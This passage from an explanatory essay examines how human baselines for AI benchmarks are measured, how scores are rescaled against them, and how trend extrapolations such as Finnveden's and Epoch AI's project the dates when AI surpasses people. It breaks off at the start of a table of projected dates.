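Human scores on the first edition, ARC-AGI-1, are similarly split. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) traces the high score to two people, who scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles. In *H-ARC* (2024), researchers tested 948 crowd workers on the public evaluation puzzles, giving them three tries at each puzzle and paying a flat $10 plus a possible $1 bonus. They averaged about 64%. OpenAI's o3-preview scored 76% to 88% in late 2024, which was above the crowd workers' average but below both of the high scorers.

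### Tests without a human score

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, has no overall human score. Until someone provides one, the claim that AI has surpassed humans on it is neither true nor false.

The right human baseline for a benchmark can be unclear because it depends on which people are measured. Suppose a test covers 50 fields equally, and an expert scores 80% in her own field and 5% in each of the others. Her total is 6.5%. A panel of 50 such experts, each answering only the questions in their own field, scores 80%. The people who wrote the questions presumably agree with their own answer key, so their baseline would be 100%. A model that scores 40% would far outscore any single expert, reach half the panel's score, and fall 60 points short of the question writers.

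A forecaster who includes a test with no measured human score has to name a baseline in advance, and the forecast then depends partly on that choice. Leaving the test out also changes the forecast. Tests without human scores are often the hardest ones, because few people can take them and their time is expensive, so a list limited to tests with a measured baseline will tend to be easier for AI to complete. It would be odd to leave the other tests out without saying so and still write "every major benchmark".

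Cost explains many of the gaps in human baselines. ARC Prize's 515 participant sessions for ARC-AGI-2 come to between $59,000 and $77,000 in attendance fees alone, for participants who needed no qualifications. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, asks developers without a human baseline to explain why and to support the explanation, for example with an estimate of what a study would cost. Readers can then tell whether a baseline was infeasible or the developer just didn't collect one.

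### Low human scores on easy questions

People can also score badly on questions that aren't hard. The best-documented case is SuperGLUE, a set of English language tasks, most of which ask whether one sentence follows from another or what a short passage means. When *SuperGLUE* (2019) introduced it, models trailed people by nearly 20 points. Less than two years later, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) put Microsoft's DeBERTa at 90.3 and the human baseline at 89.8, but noted that a model with a higher average didn't necessarily beat people on every task.

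In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues (2023) examined how the human scores on language benchmarks were obtained. The best systems outscored people on six of the eight popular benchmarks they compared, and on six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE. The systems had answered every SuperGLUE test question, while on most tasks people had answered a sample of 100. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, that sample was 3% of the total.

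A small sample can make the human baseline too imprecise to settle a close comparison. People scored 89.0% on BoolQ, and the best of the leading systems scored 92.4%. With 100 questions, the standard error of the human score is √(0.89 × 0.11 / 100), or 3.1 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 83% to 95%, a range that includes the system's score. Testing only a few people adds a separate uncertainty that more questions can't reduce. VPCT's three volunteers all got perfect scores, but this would happen one time in eight even if only half of all adults could get one.

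Tedeschi and colleagues also found that pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and that some researchers hadn't disclosed it. The lowest-paid workers did a reading task on which AI later clearly outperformed humans. Low pay may have made these workers careless, though nobody repeated the task at a higher rate to check.

Other human errors came from the answer key. In one SuperGLUE item, readers must mark every correct answer to a question about what changes an object's motion. The key accepts "mass of the object" but rejects "the object's mass", so a careful reader loses a mark. A system trained on thousands of similar items may pick up the habits of the people who wrote the key and score well for reasons that have little to do with reading.

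Sometimes people reasonably disagree about an answer even when the key isn't wrong, because an instruction may be vague, a sentence may have two readings, or the answer may depend on the reader's background. Tedeschi and colleagues object that benchmarks nevertheless assume one correct answer per question. In SQuAD 1.1, a reading test, this disagreement directly lowered the human score. Its developers collected at least three answers to each question, treated one as the human attempt, and marked it against the others. A person whose answer started one word earlier than the rest could lose the point for an exact match.

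A hypothetical test illustrates the effect. On 80% of the questions, the answer is clear and people get 98% right. On the other 20%, people split 60 to 40, and the key records the majority view. An individual scores 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 60%, or about 90%, and a majority vote of five people would score about 94%. A model that has learnt to predict the majority view can score 98%, beating the average person by eight points although none of the questions was difficult. Predicting the majority view is a real skill, but it does not show a superhuman understanding of English.

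Some published human baselines measure only agreement. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists 79.6% as the human score on PRBench Finance, a set of professional finance tasks, but this is the rate at which human experts agreed with one another. An AI score of 85% would mean that the model matched the chosen standard more often than two experts match each other.

Difficulty and haste are more likely than disagreement over the right answers to explain why people average only about 60% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize says it allows two tries partly because some puzzles are deliberately ambiguous. With two tries, a perfect solver would always get a puzzle with two equally good answers right, and would get one with three right two-thirds of the time. Claude Opus 5's score of 90.4% suggests that at most a small share of the puzzles depend on this kind of luck, unless the model has learnt the designers' preferences.

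Tedeschi and colleagues concluded in 2023 that there was no real evidence that language models were superhuman, and no evidence that they weren't. The models they examined are long out of date, but their objection was to the human scores, which better models don't correct. A stronger model can, however, win by such a large margin that an error of a few points in the human baseline no longer matters.

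They recommend training and paying people properly, publishing each person's answers, and stating how the researchers combined those answers. Wei and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. According to General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's summary of the paper, existing human baselines are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support firm comparisons between people and AI. Wei and colleagues recommend that researchers use a checklist when designing and reporting a baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* turns much of the same advice into requirements to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, the time and resources they had, and any differences between their test and the model's.

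### A checklist for a reported human baseline

- Who were the people, how many were there, and do they match the "humans" in the claim?
- Is the score an individual average, the best result, a majority vote, or a count of everything that anyone solved? Did the AI system get the same treatment?
- Did people and AI answer the same questions, in the same edition of the test?
- How much time, how many tries and which tools did each side have?
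- Did the pay reward careful work, or did it reward speed?
- Did the developers choose the questions by looking at how these same people had answered them?
- How often do competent people disagree with the answer key, or with each other?
- Is AI's lead larger than the uncertainty in the human score?
- Did the forecaster name this baseline before seeing the AI result?

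## Rescaling scores against the starting and human baselines

A raw score of 60% might be poor on one benchmark and excellent on another, and some benchmarks count mistakes instead of correct answers. To put several tests on one chart, forecasters convert each result into a normalised score, which assigns fixed values to reference points such as the human baseline or the best AI result at launch. The choice of reference points affects how quickly AI seems to improve and how far ahead of people it seems to be, but has much less effect on the date when AI passes people on any one test.

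### The best-known chart

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, plotted AI scores on popular benchmarks with each test's first AI result at −1 and the human baseline at 0. Douwe Kiela and three colleagues added newer language benchmarks in 2023, in a post for the company Contextual AI, and gave the formula:

normalised score = (X − H) / |S − H|

X is the model's score, H is the human baseline, and S is the starting baseline, which is the best AI result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The vertical bars make the gap between S and H positive. If AI started at 40% and people score 80%, a model that scores 60% gets (60 − 80) / 40, or −0.5, which puts it halfway from the starting baseline to the human one. A model that scores 90% gets +0.25.

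Such a chart shows whether AI has passed people on a test and how long it took. Kiela and colleagues used it to argue that AI once needed decades to reach human scores and now routinely needs only a few years. GLUE, a set of English language tasks, saturated within a year. By 2023, AI was still well short of people on only one of the newer language benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard. Kiela and colleagues also warned against reading too much into the chart, because researchers had defined human performance by narrow criteria and models with "super-human" scores still failed on simple examples.

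Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) multiplies the 2023 data by 100, so AI's initial score is −100 and human performance remains 0. It labels each of the twelve benchmarks with an ability.

| Benchmark | Label on the chart |
|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwriting recognition |
| Switchboard | Speech recognition |
| ImageNet | Image recognition |
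| SQuAD 1.1 | Reading comprehension |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reading comprehension with unanswerable questions |
| GLUE | Language understanding |
| SuperGLUE | Nuanced language interpretation |
| HellaSwag | Predictive reasoning |
| MMLU | General knowledge tests |
| GSM8K | Math problem-solving |
| HumanEval | Code generation |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Complex reasoning |

These labels are broader than the tests. In HellaSwag, a model picks which of several sentences best continues a short scenario, but someone who sees "predictive reasoning" pass the human line could easily conclude that AI has mastered much more than that. The first three tests in the table are about images and speech, so they have no bearing on a forecast about language and reasoning. The data run from 1998 to 2023, so the chart leaves out o1, o3 and every later model. Our World in Data expects the next update in January 2027.

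Reports written for governments include similar charts. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) has one with a line for human-level performance. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) combines the Kiela data for six older tests with results for MMLU, BIG-Bench and GPQA from other papers, and notes that some of the early results came from AI models that weren't general-purpose. One line may come from a program that only reads handwritten digits and another from a chatbot, so even every line passing the human baseline wouldn't be enough to satisfy the single-model version of the forecast.

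### From chance to the maximum

Another common scale leaves out both the human baseline and the first AI result:

normalised score = (X − chance) / (maximum − chance)

The forecaster Lukas Finnveden extrapolated language models' scores using a scale on which random guessing gets 0 and the highest possible score gets 1.

On a multiple-choice test, if a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its normalised score is the share it knows. GPT-4's early score of 39% on GPQA, where each question has four options, becomes 14/75, or 0.19. A model that knew 19% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 39%. This interpretation doesn't hold exactly for real test-takers, who can rule out one option or fall for a plausible wrong one. The skilled non-experts who scored 21.9% on GPQA Diamond get −0.04, though they presumably knew some of the answers.

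Because the formula doesn't include H, it works for tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, which has no overall human score. But a chart on this scale doesn't show when AI passes people unless the forecaster draws a separate human line for each test, and a chart with 20 of these lines would be hard to read.

The formula requires a maximum score, and 100% may be too high. According to LabIndex, an unsigned website that tracks benchmarks, Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of GPQA Diamond's questions may be invalid. Models have since scored above 92%, so they evidently match the answer key on some of those questions. If the true maximum is 97%, a raw score of 94.6% rescales to 0.97 instead of 0.93, and the model's remaining gap to the maximum shrinks by more than half.

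### The score as a percentage of the human score

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, divides the score of each year's best model by the human baseline, so a value of 105% means the model did 5% better than the baseline. The result is easy to understand and doesn't depend on how well AI did when the benchmark launched.

However, the ratio includes points that a model could earn by guessing. MUFG's *AI Performance vs. Humans* (2025), a bank's copy of the previous year's AI Index chart, shows MMLU starting at 36% of the human baseline. With a human baseline of 89.8%, this is a raw score of about 32%, only seven points above the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions, so the model had covered about 11% of the distance from guessing to the human baseline.

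The ratio also grows quickly when the human score is low. On the competition mathematics test MATH, a doctoral student scored 40% and an olympiad gold medallist 90%. A model that scores 60% has 150% of the student's score and 67% of the medallist's.

Some readers will mistake a score measured relative to a human baseline for a raw score. Stanford HAI states that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025. The best raw score at the end of 2025 was about 81%, so the "close to 100%" figure is almost certainly a percentage of a human baseline.

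Dividing by the human score is more clearly useful when the graders are strict or inconsistent. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of open-source projects judged whether they would accept AI-written code. They also judged 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore reports a model's approval rate of 34% as 50% of the human baseline. This separates the model's shortcomings from the graders' strictness, but with only 47 changes, the standard error of the 68% is nearly seven points, so the adjusted score could easily be anywhere from 45% to 56%.

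### GPQA Diamond on all three scales

For GPQA Diamond, the starting baseline is 39%, random guessing scores 25%, the two expert baselines are 69.7% and 81.2%, and Claude Mythos Preview scores 94.6%. Before combining these figures, a forecaster has to check that they all refer to the same questions, because the full GPQA set has easier and harder parts and its own human scores.

The model's score and both expert baselines are for the Diamond questions. *Section 6*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, gives 94.55% on the 198 questions in that set. The 25% is the score expected from guessing at random among four options.

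The starting baseline very probably refers to Diamond too. OpenAI's *FrontierScience* states that GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the benchmark came out in November 2023, but doesn't say which question set. Stanford HAI's *2025 AI Index Report* (2025) reports a gain of 48.9 points on GPQA over the following year. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% on Diamond at the end of that year, and subtracting the gain leaves 38.8%. The AI Index chart that MUFG copied also supports this, since it starts GPQA at 48% of the human baseline, and 48% of 81.2% is 39%. An error of one point in the starting baseline would barely affect the results.

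| | Raw score | First formula, H = 69.7% | First formula, H = 81.2% | Chance to maximum | Percentage of 69.7% | Percentage of 81.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | −1.46 | −1.33 | 0 | 36% | 31% |
| Best model at launch | 39% | −1 | −1 | 0.19 | 56% | 48% |
| Experts whom OpenAI recruited | 69.7% | 0 | −0.27 | 0.60 | 100% | 86% |
| Experts in the original study | 81.2% | +0.37 | 0 | 0.75 | 116% | 100% |
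| Claude Mythos Preview | 94.6% | +0.81 | +0.32 | 0.93 | 136% | 117% |
| Perfect score | 100% | +0.99 | +0.45 | 1 | 143% | 123% |

For the model, the first formula gives (94.6 − 69.7) / 30.7 = +0.81 with the lower human baseline and (94.6 − 81.2) / 42.2 = +0.32 with the higher one. The model's apparent lead is two and a half times as large with the lower baseline, although its answers are the same. The chance-to-maximum score is 0.93 with either baseline.

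Mixing the sets would have distorted the result further. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* prints an expert score of 65% beside its Diamond results, but the 65% comes from the full set. With H = 65%, Claude Mythos Preview would get +1.14, which is higher than a perfect score gets with either of the Diamond baselines. (The model no longer holds the record. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis had GPT-6 Astra in first place with 96.3%.)

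Other comparisons have the same weakness. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares AI and human scores on GAIA and WebArena, two tests of AI agents, and acknowledges in a note that the two sets of scores come from different samples. No formula can correct for this, and once the scores are rescaled, readers can't see the raw figures that might have made them suspicious.

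### Why the starting baseline can't move a crossing date

When AI starts below human performance, as it does on nearly every new benchmark, the denominator in the Kiela formula is H − S, a positive number that stays the same as models improve. The numerator is X − H, so the normalised score is zero exactly when X = H, whatever the value of S.

The same holds for a projected date if the forecaster fits a straight line. If the best score after t years is X = a + bt, the normalised score is

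(a + bt − H) / (H − S)

which reaches zero at t = (H − a) / b. S has dropped out. The other two scales give the same date as well, because a model reaches 100% of the human score, or the human line on the chance-to-maximum scale, exactly when X = H.

Changing the human baseline, H, changes the date on which AI crosses it. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's o1 passed the 69.7% baseline in September 2024, while o3 was the first model to exceed 81.2%, late that year, according to Stanford HAI. The starting baseline doesn't affect the crossing date for a single test, so only the human baseline is relevant to a dispute about that date.

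The starting baseline changes how steep the line is, because each percentage point gained adds 1 / (H − S) units. If AI started 31 points below people, which is about the gap on GPQA Diamond with the lower human baseline, one point adds 0.03 units. If it started five points below, one point adds 0.2. On a chart of both tests, the line for the test with the smaller gap would climb about six times as fast, even if models gained the same number of points on each.

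Rescaling also changes any average across tests. Suppose people score 80% on test A and AI started 31 points below them. The best model now scores 84% and gains two points a year. On test B, people score 90%, and the best model scores 88% and gains one point a year. At these rates, AI passed people on A two years ago and will pass them on B two years from now.

If AI started five points below people on B, its normalised scores are now +0.13 and −0.40. Their average is −0.14 and will reach zero in about a year. If AI instead started 31 points below people on B, the second score is −0.06 and the average is +0.03, having passed zero eight months ago. The choice of starting baseline moves the date by about 20 months, without any change in what AI can do now or how fast it is improving. The claim that AI beats people on every test doesn't depend on this average, because AI won't pass people on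 B for another two years in either case.

The starting score can still affect a projection. It is often the first point in the trend, and some forecasters might also use it as the floor of a curve. Suppose a benchmark's authors test only an old model, which scores 20% in January 2025, and a year later the best model scores 50%. A straight line through these two points reaches a human baseline of 80% in January 2027. If they had instead tested the best model available and it had scored 35%, the line would reach 80% a year later. The date changes because one of the data points is different, and rescaling the same points would not change it.

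### How the chart can mislead

A tiny starting gap makes small changes in raw score look large. The line rises almost vertically and may swing back and forth between models whose raw scores differ by a point or two. A tiny gap also magnifies errors in the human score. The BoolQ human baseline came from a sample of 100 questions and had a standard error of about three points. With a starting gap of five points, an error of that size could make the real gap two points or eight, so one point of progress could equal 0.5 units or 0.125. When the gap is zero, the formula fails because it divides by zero. If AI is already ahead of people at launch, the starting point is +1 instead of −1.

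Error rates need extra care because lower is better. For example, if a speech recognition system starts with errors in 20% of words, people make errors in 6%, and a new system makes errors in 5%, the formula gives the starting system +1 and the new system −0.07. The line then starts above the human baseline and falls as AI improves, which a reader could mistake for AI getting worse on a crowded chart. The forecaster can fix this by reversing the sign of the numerator or by converting the error rates to accuracies of 80%, 94% and 95%. Either change gives the new system +0.07.

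A weak starting baseline exaggerates the speed of progress. If a benchmark's initial scores come only from small or outdated models, the first frontier model tested will score much higher, and the chart will show a sudden gain that was made before the benchmark existed. A jump in the first few months is a reason to check which models set the baseline.

A starting date that is too late has a similar effect. GPQA came out in November 2023, but GPT-4, which set the starting baseline, had been available since March. Scores rose by about 3.8 points a month from November 2023 to o3's result in December 2024, but by only about 2.3 points a month counting from GPT-4's release. The AI Index chart that MUFG copied starts even later for SuperGLUE, because its first value is already 94% of the human baseline, or about 84%. Models trailed people by nearly 20 points when SuperGLUE launched. Using the chart's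 first value as S would shrink that gap to about five points and make each later point of progress look almost four times as large.

Test conditions can also change over time. Researchers usually trained early systems on a benchmark's own example questions before testing them. After GPT-3 showed that a model could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, researchers began to give models only those examples, or none. Kiela and his co-authors noted in their post for Contextual AI that this change in testing made the lines for newer benchmarks slightly less steep.

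Values above zero are especially easy to misread. A score of +0.32 on GPQA Diamond means that the model's lead over experts is 32% as large as the gap by which GPT-4 trailed them. If GPT-4 had scored 60%, the same lead would give a score of +0.63, and if it had scored 25%, +0.24. This dependence on an old model's performance makes little sense in a measure of how far today's AI exceeds people.

The room above the human baseline also varies between tests. The highest possible value is (100 − H) / (H − S), which is +0.45 on GPQA Diamond with the higher expert baseline. On VPCT, the picture test on which three volunteers scored 100%, it is zero, so AI can never appear to be ahead. Comparing errors can give a different impression. Claude Mythos Preview gets 5.4% of the GPQA Diamond questions wrong, while the stronger group of experts gets 18.8% wrong, about three and a half times as many. That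 comparison is as accurate as saying that the model is at 117% of the experts' level, but it sounds far more impressive.

Finally, equal steps on the chart don't represent equal gains in ability. On a test with 60 easy questions, 30 moderate ones and 10 very hard ones, a modest improvement might let a model answer nearly all the easy questions at once, and the line would rise steeply. A much larger improvement, from solving the moderate questions to solving the very hard ones, would add only ten points. Near the top, a step may not reflect any difference in ability. Akhtar and colleagues point out that the one-point gap between the first and fifth models on MATH-500 is too small to be statistically meaningful. A line that flattens as it approaches the human baseline may mean that AI progress is slowing, or that only the hardest questions are left.

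## Extending the trend of one benchmark to a date

Two forecasters can agree on a benchmark's human baseline and on every score so far, but still differ by two years on when AI will surpass that baseline because they extend the trend differently. Most of the disagreement is about the shape of the curve and the height at which it levels off, which forecasters can't determine from early scores.

### From a list of scores to a date

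The forecaster first sorts the published scores by date and keeps only those higher than every earlier score. If a frontier model reached 60% last year and a small, cheap model reaches 35% this year, the forecaster drops the 35% because it doesn't measure how far AI has advanced.

The forecaster then chooses a horizontal axis, usually the date or the training compute, which is the number of calculations used to train a model. A trend over time reflects everything that improved models, including bigger budgets, better methods and more data, so anyone who extends it assumes that their combined pace will continue. A trend in compute gives the amount of compute needed to reach the human baseline, and the forecaster has to predict separately when somebody will use that much.

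The forecast date can depend heavily on how fast training compute is predicted to grow. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of the largest models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. At a factor of 4.5, models would reach 100 times today's compute in about three years. If compute only doubled each year, that would take more than six and a half years. Compute also doesn't fully determine scores. Across many models, Epoch AI found that it accounts for 45% of the variation in results on GPQA, presumably because developers with the same amount of compute use different data and methods.

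The simplest curve is a straight line, which adds the same number of points every year and sooner or later passes 100%. A logistic curve avoids this by flattening as it nears the maximum. Its formula is

logit(score) = a + b × time

where logit(score) is the natural logarithm of score / (1 − score). Here a is the logit at time zero and b is the amount by which it rises each year. The crossing date for a human baseline H is

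(logit(H) − a) / b

On a logistic curve, the ratio of right to wrong answers, score / (1 − score), grows by the same factor every year. The same growth in this ratio adds fewer points as the score nears 100%. Doubling the ratio from one to two raises the score from 50% to 67%, while doubling it from ten to twenty raises the score only from 91% to 95%.

### A worked example

Suppose the best score on a test was 40% in January 2025 and 60% in January 2026, and people average 90%. A straight line through these scores rises 20 points a year, so it covers the 50 points from 40% to the human average in 2.5 years, by July 2027.

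For the logistic curve, time zero is January 2025:

- a = ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.405
- b = ln(0.60 / 0.40) − a = 0.405 + 0.405 = 0.811 (after rounding)
- logit(H) = ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.197
- crossing date = (2.197 + 0.405) / 0.811 = 3.21 years, or about March 2028

The same calculation works without logarithms. The ratio of right to wrong answers rose from 0.67 to 1.5, a factor of 2.25. Another year at that rate gives a ratio of 3.4, or a score of 77%, and the year after gives 7.6, or 88%. A score of 90% needs a ratio of 9, which the curve reaches a couple of months into 2028.

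Now suppose that an audit finds faulty items and that nobody can score above 92%. The curve should level off at 92% instead of 100%, so the forecaster replaces score / (1 − score) with score / (0.92 − score):

- a = ln(0.40 / 0.52) = −0.262
- b = ln(0.60 / 0.32) − a = 0.629 + 0.262 = 0.891
- value at the human baseline = ln(0.90 / 0.02) = 3.807
- crossing date = (3.807 + 0.262) / 0.891 = 4.57 years, or about July 2029

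The audit pushes the date back by 16 months, though the two scores haven't changed. If people averaged 95%, the last fraction would be 0.95 / (−0.03), which is negative and has no real logarithm, so AI would never reach the baseline on this curve.

The bottom of the curve matters too. If the invented test were multiple-choice with four options and had no faulty items, the forecaster would rescale from chance to the maximum. The scores of 40%, 60% and 90% would become 0.20, 0.47 and 0.87, and the logistic crossing date would be about August 2027, seven months earlier than before. (The model has risen from knowing a fifth of the answers to knowing nearly half of them, which is faster progress than the raw scores suggest.)

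The uncertainty is harder to estimate than the date itself. Forecasters usually measure how far the scores lie from the curve and draw a band of that width around the projection. That doesn't work here, because a two-parameter curve fits two points exactly. A forecaster can instead vary the scores and see how the date changes. On a benchmark of 200 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the true scores were 37% and 63%, the logistic curve with a maximum of 100% would cross 90% in July 2027. If they were 43% and 57%, it would cross in May 2029. Errors of three points, less than one standard error, can therefore move the date by 22 months, even if the curve is the right one.

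### Finnveden's extrapolation from GPT-3

Lukas Finnveden extended the trends for a set of language benchmarks in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). OpenAI had published results for GPT-3 and seven smaller models on dozens of benchmarks in eleven categories: translation, factual questions, common sense, reading comprehension, completing passages, working out what a pronoun refers to, the SuperGLUE tasks, analogies from a college entrance exam, arithmetic, unscrambling words, and ANLI. In ANLI, a model has to judge whether a statement follows from a description, and its developers asked people to write items that would fool the models of the time.

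Finnveden rescaled each score by where it fell between chance and the maximum, but he had to guess many of the maximums. Where a human score existed, he set the maximum about 5% above it, and for translation he chose 55% on the standard measure of similarity to a human translation. He then averaged the categories with equal weight. Weighting every benchmark equally would have made overall progress seem to speed up sharply at the end, because GPT-3 had suddenly become good at arithmetic, which had ten benchmarks compared with about four and a half for the typical category.

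Plotting scores against model size would have understated the benefit of making models bigger, because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same amount of text, 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). That was far more than the small models needed, so they did unusually well for their size.

He therefore plotted scores against prediction loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln(p), and the overall loss is the average. A loss of 2.2, about what the fourth of the eight models achieved, corresponds to a typical probability of 11% for the correct token. OpenAI researchers had already published formulas, known as scaling laws, that relate this loss to a model's size and training data. Finnveden could use the benchmark trend to find the loss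 that a given score requires, and the scaling laws to find the size and data that would produce that loss. The compute then follows from a simple rule:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about 6 calculations per parameter for each token, so GPT-3's training took about 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or 3 × 10²³ calculations.

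The method works only if two models with the same loss do about equally well on the benchmarks, however they reached that loss. Finnveden was comfortable assuming this but less sure of the scaling laws, two of which contradict each other for models above roughly a trillion parameters. Above that size, he used the law that requires more compute.

He fitted both straight lines and S-shaped curves against the logarithm of the loss. He expected the straight lines to be too optimistic above about 90%. He thought the S-curves were a more sensible central guess, though more likely to be too slow than too fast. He left arithmetic, unscrambling and ANLI out of the linear projections. On arithmetic and unscrambling, models had shown no progress across several model sizes and then improved very quickly, while on ANLI even GPT-3 had barely begun to improve. He projected arithmetic and unscrambling with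 S-curves, but not ANLI.

His conclusions were about compute and money. At the prices he assumed, a dollar bought 2.4 × 10¹⁷ calculations, which gives the following costs for scaling up GPT-3.

| Increase over GPT-3 | Cost at 2020 prices | Finnveden's view of near-maximal scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | $130 million | he would be somewhat surprised if this were enough |
| 1,000 times | $1.3 billion | about the least they would take |
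| 10,000 times | $13 billion | this might be enough |
| 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | $130 billion to $1.3 trillion | more likely than not |

He thought better software would cut the cost in the last row to roughly $10–100 billion, and that cheaper hardware would cut it further, to $1–10 billion, within five to ten years.

Finnveden gave no date for this, but Epoch AI's growth rate can be used to estimate one. If compute grows 4.5 times a year, it increases 1,000-fold in 4.6 years and 100,000-fold to 1,000,000-fold in 7.7 to 9.2 years. Counting from the middle of 2020, near-maximal scores would have been possible from about 2025 and likely by 2028 or 2029. Better training methods would bring these dates forward. The benchmarks Finnveden used were much easier than today's, so even a perfect forecast for them would not have shown whether or when AI will surpass humans on the current ones.

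### How the extrapolation fared

In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden checked his curves against Google's PaLM by adding its scores to the old chart without refitting the curves. PaLM has 540 billion parameters, and Google trained it on 780 billion tokens, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. Google hadn't published PaLM's loss on the same text, so Finnveden inferred it from the model's size and data.

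PaLM's average score was right on the trend, but some categories were above it and others below. PaLM did better than projected on SuperGLUE, about as projected on common sense and reading comprehension, and worse than projected on completing passages, pronouns and factual questions. Those last three categories matter more than the average for the claim that AI will pass people on every test, because a gain on SuperGLUE can't make up for them.

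Finnveden also thought the average was less impressive than it looked. Training methods should have improved in the two years since GPT-3, so a model on the old trend was arguably a little behind. He added that his choice of S-curves had never been well motivated.

A bigger problem was that the scaling laws had changed. DeepMind's newly published work on a model called Chinchilla showed that developers could get better results from the same compute by training smaller models on more text. One reader estimated from the published graphs that performance that had seemed to require 10²⁷ calculations might now require only 10²⁵. That would bring a forecast date forward by about three years at Epoch AI's growth rate. Finnveden replied that the two studies measured loss too differently for this conversion to work. A forecast that uses compute can therefore be wrong even if the relation between loss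 and scores holds perfectly.

Finnveden (2023), the third post in the *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* series, used the Chinchilla formula for the horizontal axis. He had less data than in the earlier posts. Google hadn't disclosed the size of PaLM-2, so he relied on a leak to the press and tried a low and a high estimate of its compute. PaLM-2 was slightly above the trend with the low estimate and slightly below it with the high one. OpenAI had reported GPT-4's results on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks in his original set. GPT-4 beat the projection on school science questions, matched it on HellaSwag, and fell short on a pronoun test and a reading test that involves arithmetic, but its average was again on trend.

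These checks are mildly encouraging because the trend from eight related models held, on average, for models from two companies over three years. But Finnveden had to estimate where each new model belonged on the horizontal axis, and for PaLM-2 the uncertainty was large enough to change its result from a small success to a small failure. Several of the tests were also nearly saturated by 2023, which left little room for large projection errors.

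### Why S-curves fitted early can mislead

Finnveden had warned from the start that noisy data can't show when an S-curve will bend unless many of the points come after the bend. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why. They write the logistic curve as a rule for growth:

rate of growth = k × (1 − y/L) × y

Here y is the current value, k sets the early growth rate and L is the limit. While y is small, the term in brackets is close to 1, and L has almost no effect. At a score of 5%, the term is 0.95 if the limit is 100% and 0.90 if the limit is 50%. Growth therefore differs by only about 5%, which noise can easily hide. Early data give a good estimate of k but a poor one of L, and late data do the reverse.

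Sometimes even perfect data wouldn't be enough to predict where a curve will level off. Sandberg and colleagues describe a family of curves that grow at a constant percentage rate until they reach half of their limit. Two of these curves, one with a limit of 1 and the other with a limit of 5, can be identical until they reach 0.5.

Sandberg and colleagues find that forecasters who fit S-curves too early typically place the slowdown close to the present and are very unsure of the final level. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. People have kept predicting an imminent peak since then, while production has risen. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 projected a total of about 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. When Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the count was at least ten times as high.

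Unlike infections and oil, benchmark scores have an obvious limit of 100%, which helps forecasters. But faulty items can put the real ceiling well below that, and knowing the ceiling doesn't determine the rest of the curve. Sandberg and colleagues also plot curves that are identical up to the midpoint and have the same limit, but approach it at very different speeds. A human baseline of 90% lies in the part where these curves differ.

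A commenter on Finnveden's third post made a related objection, that S-curves don't describe how neural networks improve and that Finnveden should use "broken neural scaling laws" instead. In an ordinary power law, the remaining error shrinks by a fixed factor whenever compute grows tenfold. A broken law is several power laws joined by smooth bends, so the factor can change at each bend.

For example, suppose a model gets 50% of the questions wrong, and its error rate halves with every tenfold increase in compute. Reducing the error rate to 10% would take about 210 times as much compute, or 3.6 years at Epoch AI's growth rate. If the error rate instead halves only with every hundredfold increase from 50% onward, the same improvement would take 7.1 years. Scores up to 50% would be the same in both cases, so a forecaster who had only those scores could not tell which case applied.

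Another participant replied that Finnveden's points were too noisy to extrapolate from the last few, and suggested fitting a separate power law to scores above about 50%. This seems reasonable where enough such scores exist, but it means forecasters can't estimate a date until models pass that level, and many won't want to wait. A more flexible curve can describe a bend that has already happened, but it needs more data than a logistic curve and still can't predict where the next bend will be.

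### Epoch AI's dates for 2026 to 2030

*AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report by Epoch AI commissioned by Google DeepMind, probably has the most careful set of projected dates. Epoch AI chose benchmarks relevant to scientific research and kept only the scores of models that were plausibly the best when released. It rescaled the scores to run from random chance to a perfect result, then fitted an S-curve to them over time. The 90% band around each projection accounts for the scatter of scores around the curve and uncertainty about the curve's shape, but Epoch AI cautioned that the real uncertainty was larger.

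The mathematics charts covered FrontierMath and two high-school competitions, one of which, the AIME exam, was already largely solved. In biology, Epoch AI projected performance on ProtocolQA, a set of laboratory questions, and on two measures of how molecules fit together, which don't involve language. The table lists Epoch AI's dates for the benchmarks closest to language and reasoning.

| Benchmark | Projected to be solved | Results by October 2026 |
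|---|---|---|
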